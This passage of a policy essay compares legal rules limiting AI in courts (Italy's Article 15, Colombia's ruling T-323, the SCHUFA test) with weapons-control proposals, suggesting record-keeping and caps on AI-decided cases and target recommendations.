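| Colombia, ruling T-323 | Forbids it if the model replaces the judge's reasoning | Would forbid it for the same reason | Did not address it, but the reasoning points to a ban |

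### What drafters of weapons rules could borrow

Italy's Article 15 and paragraph 25 of the UN experts' report both list critical functions. Paragraph 25 applies only to weapons that perform every function on its list, while Article 15 reserves to judges every decision on any function it lists. An Italian court therefore cannot let software assess the evidence, even if a judge still interprets the law.

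Paragraph 25 leaves out software that only recommends targets, and the *SCHUFA* test could help cover it. States could keep the definition and add a rule that such software counts as selecting the target when officers draw strongly on its recommendation. An army could measure how strongly they do so by withholding recommendations in some training exercises and comparing officers' choices with and without them.

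The Colombian ruling also suggests that officers could be required to record their view of a proposed target, and their reasons, before seeing the software's recommendation. Holbrook's experiment shows that deciding first does not stop people from giving in to a machine, but the record would at least make it possible to count how often officers changed their minds.

Courts could borrow the idea of limits on scale from the weapons talks. A court could cap the value of claims that a program may settle, the number of orders the program may issue before someone checks a sample, and the number of drafts a judge may approve in a day. Rules on judging tend to protect the judge's role in general terms, but a judge who has to sign 200 drafts by evening has little chance of fulfilling that role.

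Both kinds of rule are hard to enforce without records. The Quebec judge's use of AI came to light because the decision cited cases that did not exist. If the model had cited only real cases, there would have been no such evidence. The American military similarly had no way of knowing which of its strikes had used AI. Courts could require judges to keep their questions to the software and the drafts it produced, so that an appeal court could see whether the judge had reached a conclusion before the software produced one.
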